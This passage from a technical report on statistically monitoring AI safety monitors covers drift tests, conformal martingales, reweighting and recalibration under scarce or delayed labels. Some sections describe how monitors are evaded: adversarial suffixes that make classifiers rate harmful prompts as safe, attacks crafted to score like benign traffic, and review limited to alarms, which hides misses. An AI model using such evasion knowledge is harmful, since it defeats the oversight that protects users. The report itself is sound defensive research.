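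This is a weaker guarantee than Ville's inequality gives. An e-process with a threshold of 20 has at least a 95% chance of never giving a false alert. An e-detector with the same threshold could give one every 20 labels on average, so it needs a much higher threshold. At 10,000, the average wait for a false alert is at least 10,000 labels, or 500 days for a company that labels 20 benign items a day. By the same definition, the chance of a false alert within the first 1,000 labels is at most 10%. The advantage is that the rule detects a rise to 20% in about 66 labels and a rise to 10% in about 446, however long the quiet period lasted. Shin and colleagues recommend the Shiryaev–Roberts rule when both rules use this general threshold, because its total is always at least as large, so it never alerts later.

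Shin and colleagues also describe a compromise in which each new bet gets a smaller stake and the stakes total at most one dollar. This restores the limit on the chance of ever giving a false alert, but the detection delay typically grows with the logarithm of the time before the change. That may be acceptable for a deployment with a known end date.

### Conformal test martingales and WATCH

A conformal test martingale uses each item's whole score, whereas the betting test uses only whether the item passed the threshold. For each new labelled item, it converts the item's rank among earlier scores to a number p between 0 and 1, breaking ties at random. If the data are exchangeable, these numbers are independent and evenly spread. The test bets against this by multiplying the evidence by a factor such as 1.5 − p, which increases the evidence when p is below 0.5. Ville's inequality then limits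 false alerts as before.

The null hypothesis is exchangeability, so harmless drift can also trigger an alert. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) reduces this problem by giving more weight to calibration items that resemble the new traffic. Its null hypothesis allows the inputs to change in the way the weights describe, but requires the relationship between inputs and labels to stay the same. A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, determines when to start reweighting and helps to diagnose the cause of an alert. If both martingales raise an alert, the inputs have probably changed too much for reweighting to help. If only the weighted martingale does, the relationship between inputs and labels has probably changed.

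In one experiment on medical spending data, the inputs shifted after 500 test items in a way that raised coverage. The ordinary martingale gave an unnecessary alert, while the weighted one adapted and stayed below its alert level. Prinster and colleagues then changed the relationship between inputs and labels and compared their detection speed with that of Podkopaev and Ramdas's methods. The monitored systems were neural networks, not probes, and predicted numbers from tables of data. The table gives the average number of labelled items between the shift and the alert over 200 runs.

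| Data set | WATCH, at most a 1% chance of any false alert | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same limit | WATCH with Shiryaev–Roberts, 20,000 items between false alerts | Podkopaev and Ramdas, same average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH was at least three times as fast under the stricter limit, but much of that advantage disappears in the last two columns. The comparison also favours WATCH because the methods test different things. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method counts only missed true values and needs extra held-out data to estimate the original error rate, while WATCH also responds to other changes in the scores. WATCH could therefore issue an alert when a monitor's benign scores change far below the threshold, even though such a change causes no false alarms.

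The first four versions of the *WATCH* paper omitted from the main theorem the assumption that each new item may depend on which values came before, but not on their order. Prinster and colleagues found a counterexample with three observations and corrected the theorem. Their experiments are unaffected because the null hypothesis they tested already satisfies the assumption. The assumption would fail if users reacted to the monitor's most recent decision.

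### Stretching a few labels with predictions

All these tests need labels, but predictions can replace some of them. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses another model to label a large sample of new items, and a small number of true labels to correct for its mistakes. The simplest estimate of the error rate is the rate computed from the predicted labels, plus the average difference between the true and predicted results on items that have both kinds of label. This correction removes the predictions' bias, so the estimate is correct on average however bad the predictions are, though good predictions make it less noisy. The method then uses this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's procedure.

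Zhang and colleagues used one true label and 15 unlabelled items per time step, and allowed a 25% chance of a false alert in their standard settings. In an image-classification test with slowly increasing noise, the error rate passed its limit at step 600. Their method issued an alert at about step 760, and the labels-only version at about step 800. A method that used no true labels issued no alert during the test. In a question-answering test with the language model Qwen2-VL-2B, harder questions arrived from step 200, and the average error passed its limit at step 280. Their method issued an alert at about step 500, and the labels-only version at about step 530.

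The predictions therefore saved 30 or 40 true labels out of roughly 200 to 250. A better labelling model helped more. The average alert came at step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

Tenzer, Tolochinsky and Romano (2026), in *Semi-Supervised Hypothesis Testing by Betting on Predictions*, instead bet on the predicted labels directly. Their test gains evidence even from inaccurate predictions and relatively few unlabelled items, but it needs an extra assumption. To test whether a label's frequency has changed, for example, the operator must assume that items with each label still look the same. New styles of attack break this assumption because they change what violations look like. If the operator also has to approximate the data distribution under the null hypothesis, the chance of a false alert rises by up to the total variation distance between the approximation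 and the true distribution.

### Tests within one output

Some sequential tests follow a single output or agent run, rather than a deployment over weeks, and restart for the next one. Their null hypothesis is that the output is safe or that the run will succeed. They can stop a bad output early, but they don't test whether the monitor's calibration is still valid.

*E-valuator* (2025) scores each step of an agent's run and compares how likely the sequence of scores would be in failed and in successful runs. The ratio of these likelihoods, updated at each step, is used as evidence of failure. A simpler monitor considers each score separately and raises an alarm as soon as one crosses a fixed threshold.

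*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches using the same scores and calibration data. In one task, the monitors had to catch wrong solutions to mathematical problems by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and Mistral-7B, which solved 26%. In the others, they had to catch harmful content in two data sets, FineHarm and Anthropic Red Teaming. Separate models scored the text, so none of the monitors read activations. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the study, gives these figures for a false-alarm target of 20%. The last two columns show how much of the output, on average, came before the alarm.

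| Data | Caught by threshold | Caught by *E-valuator* | Output before alarm, threshold | Output before alarm, *E-valuator* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral-7B | 80% | 80% | 35% | 40% |
| Mathematics, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75% | 76% | 40% | 49% |
| FineHarm | 99.5% | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Anthropic Red Teaming | 32% | 54% | 26% | 55% |

The threshold was competitive on three of the four rows. On Anthropic Red Teaming, the sequential test caught far more harmful conversations, probably because the scores separated safe from harmful conversations poorly and several weak signals together were more informative than any one. The threshold's alarms came earlier on average on that data set, but this is hard to interpret because each monitor's average covers only the conversations it caught. One version of *E-valuator* exceeded its false-alarm limit on Mistral's solutions at targets of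 5% and 10%.

The quality of the score mattered more than the choice between these methods. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the separate scoring model with Mistral's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to use. At a 30% false-alarm target, the share of wrong solutions caught fell from over 90% to around 50%.

*CURA* (2026) applies CUSUM within single runs of agents that operate a computer. With a certified 5% false-alarm limit, the test caught 28% of failing runs, with a median of 42 steps left. With a 20% limit, it caught 61%, with 19 steps left. The measured false-alarm rates were 2.4% and 15.9%, but they come from the same successful runs that were used to set the thresholds, so they are not an independent check.

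Drift can invalidate the calibration of any of these within-output monitors, so an operator who uses them still needs a test across the deployment.

### What to do after an alert

*Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) lists recalibration, human review, a fallback system and suspension of the affected feature as possible responses, and notes that the old guarantees may need to be suspended and rebuilt. For a monitor with a certified threshold, rebuilding the guarantee means collecting a fresh set of labelled benign units, certifying a new threshold on them, and restarting the drift test with the evidence at 1.

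The labels that triggered the alert can't simply serve as the new calibration set, because some may predate the drift. The test also stopped because they contained unusually many false alarms, so a threshold based on them could be too high. Even fresh data support the new certificate only if the traffic has settled. If traffic is still changing while reviewers collect the data, the new threshold may be out of date when it goes live.

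Each new certificate also adds another chance of error. If the company certifies ten thresholds, each with a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 40% if the errors are independent, and could reach 50% otherwise. The company can limit this combined chance by dividing one total error allowance among all the attempts. The table shows the minimum number of benign units needed to certify a 5% false-alarm limit, using the rule from the start of the report with a smaller δ each time.

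| Attempt | 5% error allowed every time | Allowance halves each time, 5% in total | Allowance falls with the square of the attempt number, 5% in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 72 | 69 |
| 2 | 59 | 86 | 96 |
| 5 | 59 | 126 | 131 |
| 10 | 59 | 194 | 158 |

The sample size grows only with the logarithm of 1/δ, so each of ten certificates with a joint guarantee needs at most about three times as much data as a separate one. The company must count every attempt, including those it discards, as Dubey and Huo require. Otherwise it could keep drawing calibration sets until one gave a threshold as low as it wanted, and that threshold would be wrong with probability greater than δ.

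*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) discusses the same problem for AI systems that leave the market and later seek certification again. Halving the allowance each time limits the chance of ever issuing a false certificate, whereas resetting it gives no overall limit. A third schedule, alpha-investing, restores some of the allowance after each successful certification. It suits systems that recertify often, but it limits roughly the share of certificates that are false rather than the chance of issuing any false certificate.

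The drift test needs its own error allowance, which can be larger because a false drift alert leads only to an unnecessary recalibration, while a wrong certificate leaves the company with a threshold that may stay above the limit for months.

### The uncovered period

No certificate covers the time between the start of harmful drift and the alert. A test that rarely gives false alerts needs evidence before it alerts, and that evidence can only come from items that arrive after the drift starts. The table applies the betting test to a company that receives 49,500 benign requests a day and labels a random 20 of them. It assumes that the bet is the best possible one for each new rate and that the test starts when the drift does.

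| False-alarm rate after drift | Labels until alert | Days until alert | False alarms above the 5% limit by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21 | 1 | 8,000 |
| 10% | 145 | 7 | 18,000 |
| 6% | 3,020 | 151 | 75,000 |

Small drift causes more extra false alarms in total before it is detected than large drift does, because halving the excess rate makes detection take roughly four times as long. Labelling 200 items a day instead of 20 would cut all the delays and totals to a tenth. Setting a tolerance avoids alerts over small increases but means accepting the extra false alarms they cause.

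After an alert, the company can re-examine traffic from the period the guarantee didn't cover. With CUSUM, the last label at which the evidence was below 1 gives a rough estimate of when the drift began. For past false alarms, the company can mostly just apologise to users. If the test concerns the miss rate, some of the missed violations may already have caused harm.

The absence of an alert doesn't show that the guarantee still holds. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) ran a betting test on a filter that estimates a robot's state. At the highest of three levels of drift, only 9 of 20 runs produced an alert within 500 steps, and the median alert came around step 143.

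## What can be detected and repaired without labels?

Reviewers can label only a small share of traffic, often days late, but the monitor scores every request immediately. Operators can use these scores, or the activations behind them, to detect that traffic has changed, but they need further assumptions to conclude that the false-alarm or miss rate has risen.

A harmless change can trigger an alert, as with the cooking questions in the previous section. For example, many benign requests might start to score 0.2 instead of 0.05, which leaves the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 0.6 unchanged.

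Suppose nobody attacked the model while the company collected its calibration data. Attackers then start sending violations whose scores have the same distribution as benign scores. The overall score distribution doesn't change, so no test on scores can detect the attack. If the false-alarm rate is 5%, the monitor misses 95% of these violations.

Even a visible change can be ambiguous. In the earlier example, benign scores centre on 0, violation scores centre on 3, and the threshold is 1.64. If violations make up 1% of traffic, the monitor flags 5.9% of all requests. That share falls to 5.0% if attackers learn to make violations score like benign requests, but also if benign requests replace the violations.

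Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, tested a set of label-free indicators on about 590,000 transactions from a fraud-detection data set, with simulated label delays of 30 to 180 days. The indicators detected drift in every monitoring window when the inputs changed, but detected none when the relationship between inputs and fraud changed while the input distribution stayed the same. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes the opposite error, in which tests on inputs are too sensitive because they don't account for the model's performance.

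### Comparing scores and embeddings

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic compares two samples of scores. It is the largest difference, across all possible cutoffs, between the shares of the two samples at or below the cutoff. If 90% of reference scores but only 60% of recent scores are at or below 0.1, the statistic is at least 0.3. It responds to changes anywhere in the distribution, including far below the monitor's threshold.

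An operator can run a KS test after every request, comparing the latest 100 scores with a fixed reference sample. Repeating the test this often would give too many false alerts at the usual critical values. Leong instead ran the test on 50 streams without drift, recorded the highest KS value in each, and set the alert threshold at the 97th percentile of these maxima. This threshold limits false alerts only on streams of similar length and content.

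Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes internally for each input. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two embeddings are. The common Gaussian kernel is

k(x, y) = exp(−‖x − y‖² / 2σ²),

which equals 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 for distant ones. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the reference sample, plus the average similarity within the new sample, minus twice the average similarity between them. With this kernel, the true MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical. To set an alert level, the operator can repeatedly shuffle reference embeddings into two groups and see how large the MMD gets by chance.

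MMD can detect a new style of attack that changes the activations but not the probe's scores. It can also raise many irrelevant alerts, because a linear probe uses only one direction among thousands, so most changes in the activations don't affect its score.

### A test on four safety classifiers

Leong tested these methods on safety classifiers, which read text and estimate the probability that it is unsafe. None of the classifiers was a probe on another model's activations. DeBERTa and Text-Moderation are small classifiers with 86 million parameters each, while Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma are language models with 8 billion and 9 billion parameters.

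Each test stream contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from one of five shifted collections. The main KS experiment combined four classifiers, five shifts, 20 random seeds and two window sizes, for 800 runs. The first 100 or 200 scores, depending on the window size, served as the reference sample.

Leong counted a detection only if the alert came after the shift and a paired stream without a shift gave no alert. By this standard, 694 of the 800 runs (86.8%) succeeded. Every shifted stream eventually gave an alert, so the other 106 runs failed only because of false alerts. The average delay was 39.7 prompts with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. The table gives the average delay over both window sizes.

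| Classifier | Paraphrased harmful prompts | Singlish | Long contexts | Known jailbreaks | Adversarial suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 28 | 32 | 25 | 24 | 37 |
| Text-Moderation | 35 | 33 | 30 | 25 | 25 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 70 | 94 | 47 | 42 | 28 |
| ShieldGemma | 86 | 83 | 44 | 28 | 28 |

These delays measure how quickly the test detects a constructed change in scores, not how quickly it detects a loss of accuracy. The prompts were all harmless before the shift and mostly harmful after it, so even a perfect classifier would have triggered an alert. The long-context results are even harder to interpret, because Leong's code cut each text to 1,000 characters, which removed the harmful passage from 200 of the 300 examples.

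When the classifier was failing, the test did much worse. Leong took 22 prompts with suffixes optimised to make DeBERTa rate them as safe, and streamed them through the classifiers. The test on DeBERTa's scores detected the change in only 2 of 40 runs. The small number of prompts explains part of this, because the test detected the change in only 14 of 40 runs even on the scores of Llama Guard, which still rated most of the prompts as unsafe.

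The KS test can raise false alerts when harmless prompts are varied. Leong mixed harmless prompts from five sources, including code, creative writing and multi-turn conversations, and removed every prompt that DeBERTa scored above 0.5, so the remaining prompts couldn't cause a false alarm at that threshold. The KS test's false-alert rate still rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Setting the alert level on representative mixed traffic reduced it to 2.6%. A company that sets its alert level on one curated set of prompts should therefore expect many false alerts from ordinary users, although Leong ran this experiment only on DeBERTa.

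Attackers may also arrive gradually. In a simulation based on DeBERTa's scores, the KS test detected 80% of shifts only when at least 20% of prompts came from the shifted distribution. CUSUM, the restarting test from the previous section, needed only 4%, with a delay of about 930 prompts. But it isn't clear that CUSUM would work on real traffic. Two runs of the mixed-traffic experiment gave false-alert rates of 100% and 6.6%, and Leong did not explain the discrepancy.

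Leong tested MMD on the classifiers' own embeddings, in 120 streams covering three of the shifts. MMD issued an alert in every stream at the first opportunity, after 100 shifted prompts. This was an easier task than the KS test's, because every MMD window contained only shifted prompts. The false-alert rate ranged from 0% for ShieldGemma to 10% for Llama Guard, but each classifier's rate was based on only 30 windows.

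### Reusing one reference sample

The conformal test martingales of the previous section limit the chance of ever giving a false alert, but they compare each new score with all earlier ones by rank. After a shift, the shifted scores join this comparison sample, so later scores look increasingly normal. A fixed reference sample avoids this, but then the ranks are no longer independent.

With three reference scores, for example, a new score can fall into one of four gaps: below all three, between two neighbours, or above all three. The first new score falls into each gap with probability 1/4. If it lands in the top gap, that gap is probably wide, so the next score lands there with probability 2/5 and in each of the others with probability 1/5. A test that kept assuming 1/4 would treat repeated scores in the top gap as evidence of drift.

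A larger reference sample reduces the bias, but the bias doesn't average out as more new items arrive. With 100 reference scores, the average rank of new items, on a scale from 0 to 1, typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.03 even without drift. A test that assumes exactly 0.5 will eventually detect this difference and issue a false alert. Leong simulated a betting test on 500-prompt streams without drift. The test gave false alerts on at most 0.8% of streams when it used the true mean score, and on 1.0–4.5% when it estimated the mean from 500 reference scores.

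One solution is to charge for each bet. Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026), in *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, describe the conditional conformal test martingale of Shaer and colleagues, which multiplies the evidence by

1 + κ(η(p − 1/2) − |η|ε).

Here p is the share of reference scores at or below the new score, η is the bet, and κ keeps the factor from becoming negative. The term ε bounds the error in p from using a finite reference sample. For n reference scores, it equals √(log(2/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the chance that the bound fails. With δ = 5%, ε is 0.04 for 1,000 scores and 0.30 for 20. The average p must differ from 0.5 by more than ε before the evidence grows steadily. The chance of ever giving a false alert is at most α + (1 − α)δ, or 9.75% when α and δ are both 5%.

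Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, instead calculate the dependence exactly. If n reference scores create n + 1 gaps and N_j of the t − 1 earlier items fell into gap j, the next item falls there with probability

(1 + N_j)/(n + t).

Kuang and Xia's test bets against these probabilities, so it needs no correction. In one experiment, the tests monitored how uncertain an image classifier's predictions were on heavily distorted pictures. With 50 reference pictures, Kuang and Xia's test detected 80% of shifts within 20 pictures, while the conditional martingale took 94. With only 20 reference pictures, their test took 28, and the conditional martingale didn't reach 80% within 5,000.

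Kuang and Xia's test is less demanding but has a weaker guarantee. It limits the probability of a false alert averaged over reference samples, much as split conformal prediction's guarantee averages over calibration sets. They also prove that no test can limit this probability for every individual reference sample, whatever the distribution, and still detect shifts better than chance. The conditional martingale avoids this result by allowing its guarantee to fail for a share δ of reference samples.

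The size of the reference sample also limits detection, however long the test runs. Even an endless stream of new scores, which would determine the new distribution exactly, adds no information about the old one. Suppose reference scores are normally distributed and new scores are shifted up by 0.1 standard deviations. With a 5% false-alert limit, Kuang and Xia's formula gives a chance of ever detecting the shift of at most 26% with 100 reference scores and at most 94% with 1,000.

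A test that bets only on scores moving up or down can miss a harmful change in their spread. If the standard deviation of benign scores rises from 1 to 1.5 while their mean stays at 0, the false-alarm rate at a threshold of 1.64 rises from 5% to 14%, but the average rank remains 0.5. In Kuang and Xia's simulations, the tests based on average ranks almost never detected this change within 1,000 items, while a version that bets on how far scores lie from the median almost always detected it. Splitting the initial stake between the two bets protects against both kinds of change and delays detection only slightly.

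Like the betting test of the previous section, the conditional martingale loses evidence during quiet periods. Liu and colleagues found that its median detection delay grew about ninefold when 4,000 items without drift came first. They therefore split the initial stake among bettors who each hold their money until a different start time, similar to Shin and colleagues' compromise. The delay then grows only with the logarithm of the quiet period's length, which Liu and colleagues prove is the best possible rate for a test that limits the probability of ever giving a false alert. On simulated data and distorted photographs, their test detected shifts two to five times faster than earlier martingales after 4,000–8,000 items without drift.

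These rank tests need a single number per item. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for embeddings, which contain many numbers. The test keeps updating a learned function that distinguishes recent items from older ones. Before each new item arrives, the test bets that the function will be higher on that item than on average over a fixed calibration set. The function must be learned without the calibration set, or the comparison would be biased. These adaptive tests detected shifts in text and images faster than fixed ones at the same false-alert level. The guarantee covers only the average wait until a false alert and holds only as the calibration set becomes very large, although 30 items were enough in the experiments.

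### Reweighting old calibration data

If only the mix of traffic has changed, the operator may be able to correct the threshold without new labels. Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, assumes covariate shift: some inputs become more common and others less, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Each calibration item receives the weight

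w(x) = (density of x in new traffic) / (density of x in calibration traffic),

and the threshold comes from the weighted ranking of scores.

Suppose 80% of benign calibration requests are chat and 20% are coding. A threshold gives false alarms on 2% of the chat requests and 17% of the coding requests, which is 5% overall. If coding grows to half of benign traffic, the overall rate rises to 9.5%. The operator can calculate this from the old data by giving chat requests a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and coding requests a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. Raising the threshold until the weighted rate is 5% corrects for this change, provided that benign requests of each kind still score as they did before.

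Real inputs don't divide neatly into two groups, so the operator has to estimate the weights, commonly by training a classifier to distinguish calibration items from new ones. If the classifier gives an item a probability p of being new, the odds p/(1 − p), corrected for unequal sample sizes, estimate the item's weight.

This estimate failed for three of Leong's four classifiers. Each embedding contained between 768 and 4,096 numbers, but there were only 300 calibration prompts. With more numbers than examples, a linear classifier can usually separate any two samples perfectly, even if they come from the same distribution. It then gives every calibration prompt a near-zero probability of being new, and therefore a near-zero weight. Leong's method raised all these weights to its minimum of 0.1. Since equal weights are the same as no reweighting, the correction did almost nothing, and it gave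 no error message.

The usual diagnostic, the effective sample size (Σw)²/Σw², is misleading here. A low value normally indicates that a few items have most of the weight, but after the collapse it was about 300, the highest possible value. The small improvements that remained came at least partly from the formula, which gave the new item a fixed weight of 1 and so moved the threshold from the 90.3% quantile to the 93.0% quantile regardless of the data.

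Only DeBERTa avoided the collapse. Reweighting raised its coverage on paraphrased prompts from 39.5% to 78.5%, still below the 90% target, but raised its coverage on adversarial suffixes by only two percentage points.

Leong then used principal component analysis to reduce the embeddings to the 32 directions in which they varied most. On the known jailbreaks, coverage rose from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69.0% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. With 64 dimensions, ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again, and with 128, both models' weights did. Leong didn't measure whether the reduction restored coverage under the other shifts.

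A check on held-out data can reveal when perfect separation is an artefact. Leong randomly split Text-Moderation's embeddings of ordinary prompts into two groups and trained a classifier to tell them apart. It reached 94% accuracy on its training data but an AUROC of only 0.53 on held-out data, so almost nothing it had learned generalised. If a classifier also perfectly separates held-out calibration items from held-out new traffic, the calibration set may contain nothing like the new traffic. Reducing the dimensions would then only hide that difference, and the operator would need new labels.

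The recovered coverage is weak evidence that reweighting can repair a monitor. Leong's calibration prompts were all harmless and the new ones all harmful, so the labels changed along with the inputs, and the theorem for covariate shift doesn't apply. The prediction sets could also contain both labels. Such a set always counts as correct, but it sends the prompt to a reviewer. Leong didn't measure how often this happened, so much of the improvement may have come from extra review.

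### Realigning activations after an update

A model update is easier to repair, because the operator can run the same prompts through both versions of the model. Each prompt then gives a pair of activations, and the old one shows the probe's expected input. Duan used such pairs to repair the probes that fine-tuning had made stale:

1. Run a set of unlabelled prompts through the old and the updated model, and record the activations at the probe's layer.
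2. Fit a matrix that maps each new activation as closely as possible to the old one for the same prompt.
3. During deployment, multiply each new activation by this matrix and give the result to the original probe.

The probe has already learned from labelled data, so the matrix only has to undo the shift in the activations. For each update to a model, all probes on the same layer can share one matrix.

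Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of probe and update, and it repaired all 111 that needed repair. The criterion was lenient, as a repair counted if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought it above 0.70, but typical results were much better. Probes for personal information had lost 0.13–0.15 AUROC and returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. Probes for harmful requests returned to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. Random rotations and matrices fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes worse, so the repair depends on matching the right activations.

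The method can't repair drift in the traffic, because a new kind of request has no earlier counterpart to match. It also needs access to the old model. Duan measured ranking rather than false alarms at a fixed threshold, so even a fully repaired probe needs a new certificate. If the traffic hasn't changed and the probe reads only prompts, the operator can rescore the old labelled calibration prompts with the updated model. These prompts must be separate from the ones used to fit the matrix. A probe that reads the model's answers may need new labels, because the updated model may answer differently.

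Duan also predicted which probes would go stale before testing them on the updated model, using features such as the type of update and the geometry of the old activations. For update types that were not in the predictor's training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual loss was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best simple average. For an unseen model, the predictor was only slightly better than the average, at 0.67 against 0.64. Such predictions can help an operator decide which probes to check first, but they can't replace the checks.

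### Predicting the monitor's errors

Another approach to harmful drift is to estimate the monitor's errors. The simplest estimate uses the monitor's confidence. If its probabilities are accurate, an item with an 80% chance of being a violation has a 20% chance of being a false alarm when flagged. Solozobov points out that drift can make these probabilities inaccurate, and that the resulting estimates usually overstate performance.

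Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict the first model's errors. They don't rely on its exact predictions, only on its ability to identify items with large errors:

1. On labelled data, choose a cutoff for the true error and another for the predicted error, so that most items above the second cutoff are also above the first.
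2. During deployment, record the share of unlabelled items whose predicted error is above its cutoff.
3. Issue an alert when a lower confidence bound on this share is high enough to imply that large errors have become more common.

The limit on false alerts depends on the assumption that, averaged over the deployment so far, items with a high predicted error but a low true error are no more common than in the calibration data. Suppose such items made up 2% of the calibration data. If 20% of deployment items so far have a high predicted error, the assumption implies that at least 18% have a high true error. But if a harmless new topic leads the second model to overestimate errors, the assumption can fail and the test may issue a false alert.

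In the original 2024 experiments, on tables of data such as house prices and bicycle rentals, the error predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in errors but still identified 40–90% of the items with large errors. In the calibration data, fewer than 20% of the items they selected were false alarms. In deployment, this share was almost always below 25% but sometimes reached 40%. Amoukou and colleagues don't claim their assumption always holds exactly, but they report only small violations in realistic settings.

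The assumption limits false alerts but doesn't guarantee detection. If a new attack gets past the monitor and the second model also predicts a low error, the test raises no alert. To catch the monitor's misses, the second model has to identify violations that the monitor can't, which makes it another monitor. This can be useful if the second model is more accurate but needs too much compute to run on all traffic. A small random sample of true labels gives better protection because it can reveal violations that both models miss.

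*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models to detect deterioration, and proves that this can work under certain assumptions about the shift. Leong tried a simpler disagreement check on single prompts. After an attack on DeBERTa, 49 harmful prompts scored as safe. Leong compared DeBERTa's score for each prompt with a second classifier's, and raised an alarm if the gap was larger than on 95% of ordinary inputs. This caught 37 of the 49 with Llama Guard as the second classifier, and 46 with Text-Moderation. Random suffixes of the same length triggered only 6 alarms with Llama Guard, so unusual text alone doesn't explain the result.

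Disagreement works only if the second classifier isn't fooled in the same way. Leong also optimised suffixes against two versions of a larger DeBERTa model at once, with full access to both. Of the 13 prompts that both versions originally rated unsafe, both rated 6 safe with the suffixes added.

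## Which labels does recalibration need, and how many?

An attack that fools every model the operator runs shows up only in true labels. Most operators already get some of these labels because people review the monitor's alarms. These reviews show which alarms were false, but not which violations the monitor missed.

### When people review only alarms

If reviewers see only flagged items, every violation they label is one the monitor caught. Under the miss rule, the threshold can then only rise, so the monitor misses more and more violations that reviewers never see.

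Suppose violation scores are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, and the threshold starts at 0.525, where the monitor misses the intended 5% of violations. With η = α = 0.05, each catch raises the threshold by 0.0025. The table shows what happens on average.

| Violations received | Threshold | True miss rate | Miss rate in the review records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.525 | 5% | none yet |
| 100 | 0.712 | 42% | 0% |
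| 200 | 0.826 | 65% | 0% |
| 500 | 0.961 | 92% | 0% |

This is a case of the selective labels problem, in which a system's decisions determine which of its errors anyone can see. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2024), in *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback*, describe the same loop in document search, where a user can point out the right document only if the search returned it. A method that ignores failed searches overestimates its accuracy, so it returns fewer documents and fails more often. In the original 2024 tests, a version of ACI that updated its record of past scores only when it saw the true label missed its 90% coverage target on all three tasks: image classification, document search and auction prices.

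Reviewing only alarms affects the false-alarm rule much less. Reviewers see every false alarm, and when violations are rare, the operator can treat all unflagged items as benign with little error. If 1% of emails are phishing, this assumption mislabels at most 500 of 50,000, even if the monitor misses every phishing email. A rule set to produce false alarms on 1% of legitimate mail would then settle at 1.01% at worst. An operator who cares only about review workload therefore needs no labels beyond those the reviewers already produce.

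### Labels that arrive late

If reviewers find and label every violation before the next one arrives, the miss rule needs 1,050 labelled violations for the two-point bound at η = 0.05. Late labels weaken this guarantee because the threshold keeps moving in response to old decisions. If up to D violations are waiting for labels at any time, the threshold can overshoot by D extra steps. The average miss rate over K labelled violations then lies within

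(1/η + 1 + D) / K

of the target. Suppose a company receives 500 violations a day and reviewers return all the labels overnight. When the company processes the first label of a batch, 499 are still waiting, so the two-point bound takes 26,000 labelled violations, or 52 days.

The overshoot can also overwhelm reviewers with flagged requests. In the earlier example, the scores moved down to between 0.2 and 0.7, so the old threshold of 0.525 missed 65% of violations and the correct one was 0.225. On the first day after this shift, the monitor would miss 325 of 500 violations, 300 more than the target allows. With η = 0.05, the overnight update would lower the threshold by 15, to about −14.5. The monitor would then flag every request for the next twelve days, while the 500 violations it caught each day slowly raised the threshold.

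A step of 0.001 would lower the threshold by 0.30, exactly the right amount. But the two-point bound would then require 75,000 labelled violations, which would take 150 days. An operator with slow reviewers therefore has to choose between a threshold that overcorrects and a guarantee that takes months to become useful.

### Labels sampled with a known probability

Few companies can label everything. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, handle missing labels by dividing each update by the probability p that the label would arrive. For a monitor, each labelled violation changes the threshold from t to

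t + (η/p)(α − miss),

and an unlabelled violation leaves it unchanged. If the operator labels 1% of items at random, each label counts a hundredfold, so the threshold moves on average as it would if every item had a label.

The expected miss rate over K violations, labelled or not, then lies within (1/η + 1/p)/K of the target. With p = 1% and η = 0.05, guaranteeing an expected miss rate within two percentage points of the target takes 6,000 violations, of which about 60 get labels. But a single labelled miss would lower the threshold by 4.75, far below every possible score. To keep the drop at the earlier 0.0475, the operator has to reduce η to 0.0005. The same guarantee then takes 105,000 violations, of which about 1,050 get labels, so sampling saves no labelled violations when the threshold moves in equally small steps.

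Zhao and colleagues' bound can hold only on average over which items get labels, although they state it as a limit on the actual error rate. If the random audit selects no violations, the threshold never moves, however many the monitor misses. For this reason, Wang, Zecchin and Simeone (2025) state their guarantee as an average in *Mirror Online Conformal Prediction with Intermittent Feedback*. They tested their method on using radio signals to locate devices inside three buildings, with labels for 50%, 30% and 10% of positions respectively. The error rate converged to the 10% target over 2,400 positions.

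The probability of being labeled may differ between items, so an operator can label high-scoring ones more often. But Wang and colleagues' bound gets worse as the smallest probability falls. If the operator reviews only alarms, unflagged items have zero probability of being labeled, and weighting can't correct for their missing labels.

The operator must also know the probability that a case gets labeled. User complaints usually fail this requirement because nobody knows what share of missed violations users report. If users report mainly the most harmful ones, complaints also make the monitor's misses look more harmful than they typically are.

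### Labels that appear only when the prediction is right

In document search, the user can say that the right document is missing from the results without knowing which one it is. Researchers call this semi-bandit feedback. The method always receives feedback on whether its prediction set contained the true label, but it receives the label itself only when the set contained it.

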